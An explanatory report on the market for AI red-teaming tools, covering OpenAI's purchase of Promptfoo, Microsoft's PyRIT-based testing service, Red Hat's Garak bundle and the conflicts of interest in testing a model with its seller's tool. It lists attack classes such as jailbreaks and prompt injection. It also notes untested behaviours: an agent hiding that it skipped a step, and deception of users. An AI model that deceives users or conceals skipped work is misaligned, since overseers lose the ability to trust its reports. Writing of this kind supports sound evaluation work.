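A toolkit's developer can write the map and build the audit trail, but getting a regulator or customer to trust the result takes an assessor with a recognised qualification. The EU has drawn up a list of codes for the kinds of AI system an assessor is competent to judge, including one for AI agents. In Illinois, an auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety.

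There may not be enough qualified evaluators at first. Evaluators need steady work to train staff, and companies will not pay for an evaluation until a law or customer requires one. The EU's code excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators also reduces demand for them.

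## What changes when an AI platform absorbs the tool?

A company that builds AI agents on a large platform already has an account there, a contract and a record of what its agents do. If the platform's owner adds safety tests, the company can run them without choosing a tool or building all the complements itself. OpenAI, Microsoft and Red Hat have each started to offer such tests. This will probably lead more application developers to test, but mostly for faults that worry paying customers. Some will also test a model with a tool owned by the company that sells the model.

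### Why the platform gains

Moore told companies to add complements to a tool until customers had a reason to buy it. When an AI platform absorbs the tool, the tool itself becomes a complement to the platform. An insurance company that wants AI agents to handle claims may refuse a platform that gives it no way to test them, so the platform's owner needs a testing tool to complete its own whole product.

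The economist David Teece (1986) asked in *Profiting from technological innovation* why inventors often earn little from their inventions while imitators and others do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are what a company needs to make money from the invention, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support. Moore's complements are things the customer needs, though support belongs in both groups.

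Teece's revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, which invented the CAT scanner. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. The scanner was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI was badly placed to provide either.

AI testing tools are much easier to copy than a scanner. Promptfoo, PyRIT and Garak all have licences that let anyone copy, change and sell the code. Their makers also have little bargaining power, because their tools need access to the platform's agents and logs, and the platform's owner has many tools to choose from. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools.

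The platform's owner also decides which tests run by default. Google and Facebook got thousands of developers to use static analysis by switching it on for them. A default saves the team a decision and some work, so even a team that has never heard of prompt injection gets a result.

A default can also change whether a company prefers to know about a fault. Switching off a default test may leave a record, whereas never installing a testing tool leaves none. The voice-cloning company would be $2,500 worse off for running the impersonation test, even with no set-up cost. But if a record of switching it off might cost the company $4,000 in a later lawsuit, it would leave the test on. The platform's owner has little reason to make the test a default, though, because its customer is the voice company, not the victims of fraud.

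### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Ian Webster started Promptfoo while leading a team at the chat service Discord that was releasing AI products to 200 million users. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he found that existing security scanners could not deal with prompt injection, or with a chatbot that promised users something it had no authority to deliver. He wrote the tool at night and on weekends and released the code.

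In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo, an engineer from an identity-checking firm, turned it into a company. They raised $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, then $18.4 million in July 2025. The company sold a commercial version that uses AI to attack a customer's application through conversation, analyze any attack that works and use it to look for deeper faults.

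On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a month-old platform for creating and running what OpenAI calls "AI coworkers". Frontier's agents can work inside a company's customer database or ticketing system, where a mistake can do real damage. OpenAI planned to add automated red teaming, checks during development, and reports that let customers document their tests and trace changes over time. Those reports would give a regulated buyer much of the audit trail it needs. TechInformed noted that OpenAI disclosed neither the price nor a timetable for the new features.

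OpenAI could have used the open-source code for free. By buying the company, it also got the commercial product, the customer relationships and 23 people who knew how large companies' AI systems fail. Teece's account helps to explain why these were worth paying for. He distinguished knowledge that people can write down, which is easy to copy, from tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on unless the people who have it demonstrate it.

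The two published figures for Promptfoo's users measure different things. In July 2025 the company counted more than 30 members of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, that ran its commercial platform in production. Eight months later, OpenAI's announcement put the share of the Fortune 500 using Promptfoo at "over 25 percent", which is more than 125 companies. That figure probably includes companies where a single team uses the free version, since Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that "teams at" those companies relied on Promptfoo. Growth over the eight months may also explain part of the difference.

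The older figure is therefore better evidence that whole organisations had adopted the tool. Webster and D'Angelo also reported that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and 130,000 were active each month. On those numbers, almost two-thirds of the developers who had tried it did not use it in a typical month.

The deal closed a week after the announcement. Promptfoo gave 16 March 2026 as the date it joined OpenAI, and the product directory CyberSecTools lists the same date.

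### What happened to the free version

OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and the founders promised it would keep working with many companies' models. Both had kept their promises as of November 2026. Agent Security Index found a release from 25 October and changes to the code on 9 November, the day it checked. Promptfoo has the same permissive licence and still works with models from Anthropic and others.

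The free edition allows 10,000 probes, or individual attacks, a month. If each test run counts as one probe, the bank could complete its full set of 8,850 runs once a month but not twice.

OpenAI has also directed users to Promptfoo by closing its own product. On 3 June 2026, it said it was winding down Evals, a testing service on its developer platform, and recommended Promptfoo instead. It set the shutdown for 30 November, which gave customers almost six months to move.

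OpenAI's migration guide told customers to recreate their prompts, test cases and scorers by hand, and to recheck any AI scorer before relying on it. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, a user called cboisen described following earlier instructions that mentioned a button for exporting a ready-to-run Promptfoo file. The only export cboisen could find seemed to contain past results rather than the test itself.

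Teams that used Evals learned that a platform's feature lasts only as long as its owner wants to maintain it. Promptfoo carries less of that risk because teams keep their tests in a file beside their own code and can run them on their own computers. If OpenAI stopped maintaining it, teams would still have their tests, and others could legally continue developing the software. Someone would still have to do that work, and Inspect Evals found it hard to fund.

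Large customers can now get some of the complements from OpenAI as well as the core product. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation describes a managed service for enterprises with better support for coordination, review and reporting, and directs other readers to the free tool, Promptfoo. A five-person start-up still has to supply those complements itself, though it has the least time to build them.

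### Microsoft and Red Hat

Microsoft already owned its tool, PyRIT, which it had released for security specialists and machine-learning engineers who could write their own code. In April 2025, it previewed the AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs PyRIT's attacks inside the platform where customers build AI applications, now called Microsoft Foundry. PyRIT is free, but customers pay for the scoring by usage. A report from a 2025 conference by AI Engineer describes the product as a hosted version of PyRIT with a simpler programming kit and a dashboard, so developers do not have to assemble the whole process themselves.

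In November 2025, Microsoft added a way to run tests without writing code, which would suit the former call-centre supervisor at the bank. Customers can also schedule tests or make them part of the release process. Microsoft supplies a starting set of attacks, an AI model to carry them out, a scorer and a report card.

If the bank had built its assistant in Foundry, the service could in principle take over installation, connection, isolation, computing and logs. These tasks take 86 of the 380 hours in the invented budget for the bank. The other 294 hours go to work that depends on the bank.

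Even the 86 hours are optimistic. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* documentation says the service does not support function calls, a common way for an agent to operate a company's own software. The bank's assistant might well use one to freeze a card, and the service could not then test the assistant's riskiest feature. The tests for data leaks and forbidden actions are only in English and send only one message, although a patient fraudster would probably send several. Microsoft labels many of the features as previews, which it advises against using in production.

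Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, packages Nvidia's Garak with software that generates test prompts and with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia product that blocks harmful output while an AI system is running. It built the testing part on its purchase of Chatterbox Labs, an AI-testing firm. A customer can start the whole sequence with one command, though the Garak component is still a preview.

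Most testing tools lack a way to fix the problems they find, and the guardrails supply part of this complement. A guardrail might stop the bank's assistant from reading out an account number, but the bank would still have to change its login software.

Selling both the test and the remedy also gives Red Hat a reason to find faults, because it can use each failed test to show a customer why they need guardrails. The evaluators Anderson criticised had the opposite incentive, since they could win business by asking few questions. Red Hat's incentive is strongest for faults the guardrails can block.

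It is hard to say how much these bundles have increased testing. Microsoft's announcement quotes one satisfied customer, the software company Blue Yonder, but gives no usage figures. Red Hat says, without giving a source, that most organisations either skip adversarial testing or do it by hand. It would help to know what share of Foundry customers run the tests before each release, and what share of similar companies do such testing on a platform without built-in tests.

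### What goes into the bundle

The three companies' descriptions show which tests they expect customers to want.

| What the test looks for | OpenAI's plan for Frontier | Microsoft | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Prompt injection | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Leaks of private data | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Forbidden actions or misuse of tools | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
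| Harmful content, such as hate speech | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deception of the user or developer | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

These product descriptions may be incomplete, and Promptfoo's users can write their own tests. Some listed tests are also similar to the missing ones. Microsoft's category for violent content includes descriptions of weapons, but detecting such a description doesn't measure whether a model gives someone the skill to build a weapon. Microsoft also tests whether an agent follows its user's instructions and rules. That could catch an agent that skips a step, but it isn't designed to detect an agent that hides having skipped one.

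The pattern fits the earlier argument that safety sells best as quality or security. Still, it is reasonable to leave tests for dangerous capabilities out of the bundle. A model's knowledge of biology is much the same in every product built on it, so the model's developer can test it once for everyone. Application developers also cannot retrain the model.

Some of OpenAI's evaluation work is separate from what it sells. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the groups credible partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access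 as employees.

Other gaps, such as deception and help with fraud, are harder to leave to a model developer that has never seen the finished product. The voice company would get little help from Foundry, because Microsoft's service tests only text. OpenAI and Red Hat do not list impersonation either.

The bundled tests may also be weaker than the ones OpenAI uses itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used GPT-Red, its internal automated attacker, to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, but considered it too effective to release. Criminals would want such a tool, which is a good reason to keep it private. But a customer whose agent survives Promptfoo's attacks can't assume it would survive attacks from GPT-Red, or from a criminal with a similar tool.

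### Testing a model with its seller's tool

Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, lets a team compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies side by side. OpenAI's customers may therefore use it to decide whether to switch to a competitor. Microsoft has a similar conflict of interest, since it sells access to models and suggests using its red-teaming service to pick the safest one.

OpenAI would take a big risk if it made Promptfoo's scorer lenient towards its own models, because anyone can read the code. A less visible bias could come from the choice of tests. Suppose Model A fails 16% of jailbreaks and 4% of prompt injections, while Model B fails 4% of jailbreaks and 16% of prompt injections. With equal numbers of each attack, both models fail 10% of the time. If 70% of the attacks are jailbreaks, Model A fails 12.4% and Model B fails 7.6%, so Model B looks much safer even though every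 score is correct.

Timing could have a similar effect. If OpenAI's staff discover an attack that works mainly on OpenAI's models, they have a commercial reason to fix the models before adding the attack to Promptfoo. They also have a good security reason to do this, since publishing the attack first would help criminals. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason they had acted on.

OpenAI also has a strong reason to make the tests work. Frontier's early customers include the insurer State Farm, and OpenAI would probably lose such a customer if an agent leaked policyholders' records. OpenAI's interests match the customer's best when the fault lies in how the customer set up the agent, such as giving it access to too many files, and less well when the fault lies in the model and OpenAI has no fix for it. A bundled test is therefore likely to be more trustworthy for checking the customer's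 setup than for judging the model.

Competitors and cautious buyers may still avoid a tool that an AI platform has acquired. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, argues that businesses using several suppliers' models may now prefer a neutral tester, even though Promptfoo still works with all of them. This is a forecast, and there is little evidence so far. Promptfoo's project page still lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic uses the tool. Anthropic handed its own tool, Petri, to a nonprofit instead of keeping it in-house.

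Lock-in is a bigger problem with Microsoft's Foundry service than with Promptfoo. The service does not support testing agents that run elsewhere, so a company that moves its agent to another platform has to replace its tests at the same time. It would then struggle to tell whether a change in the failure rate came from the agent or the new tests, much as METR did when it changed harnesses. The company might put off the move for that reason alone.

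Several tools are still independent of the big model sellers. Inspect is publicly funded, and AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, comes from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Agent Security Index also lists commercial services from Mindgard, Gray Swan and Adversa AI, none of which publishes its prices. Using these alternatives requires much of the set-up work that the bundle removed, so few small teams will use one for every release.

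A team can check the seller's tool without repeating every test. Before it chooses a supplier or renews a large contract, it could run a hundred of the same attacks in Inspect, with another company's model as the scorer. If the two failure rates differ widely, someone on the team should read the hundred answers.
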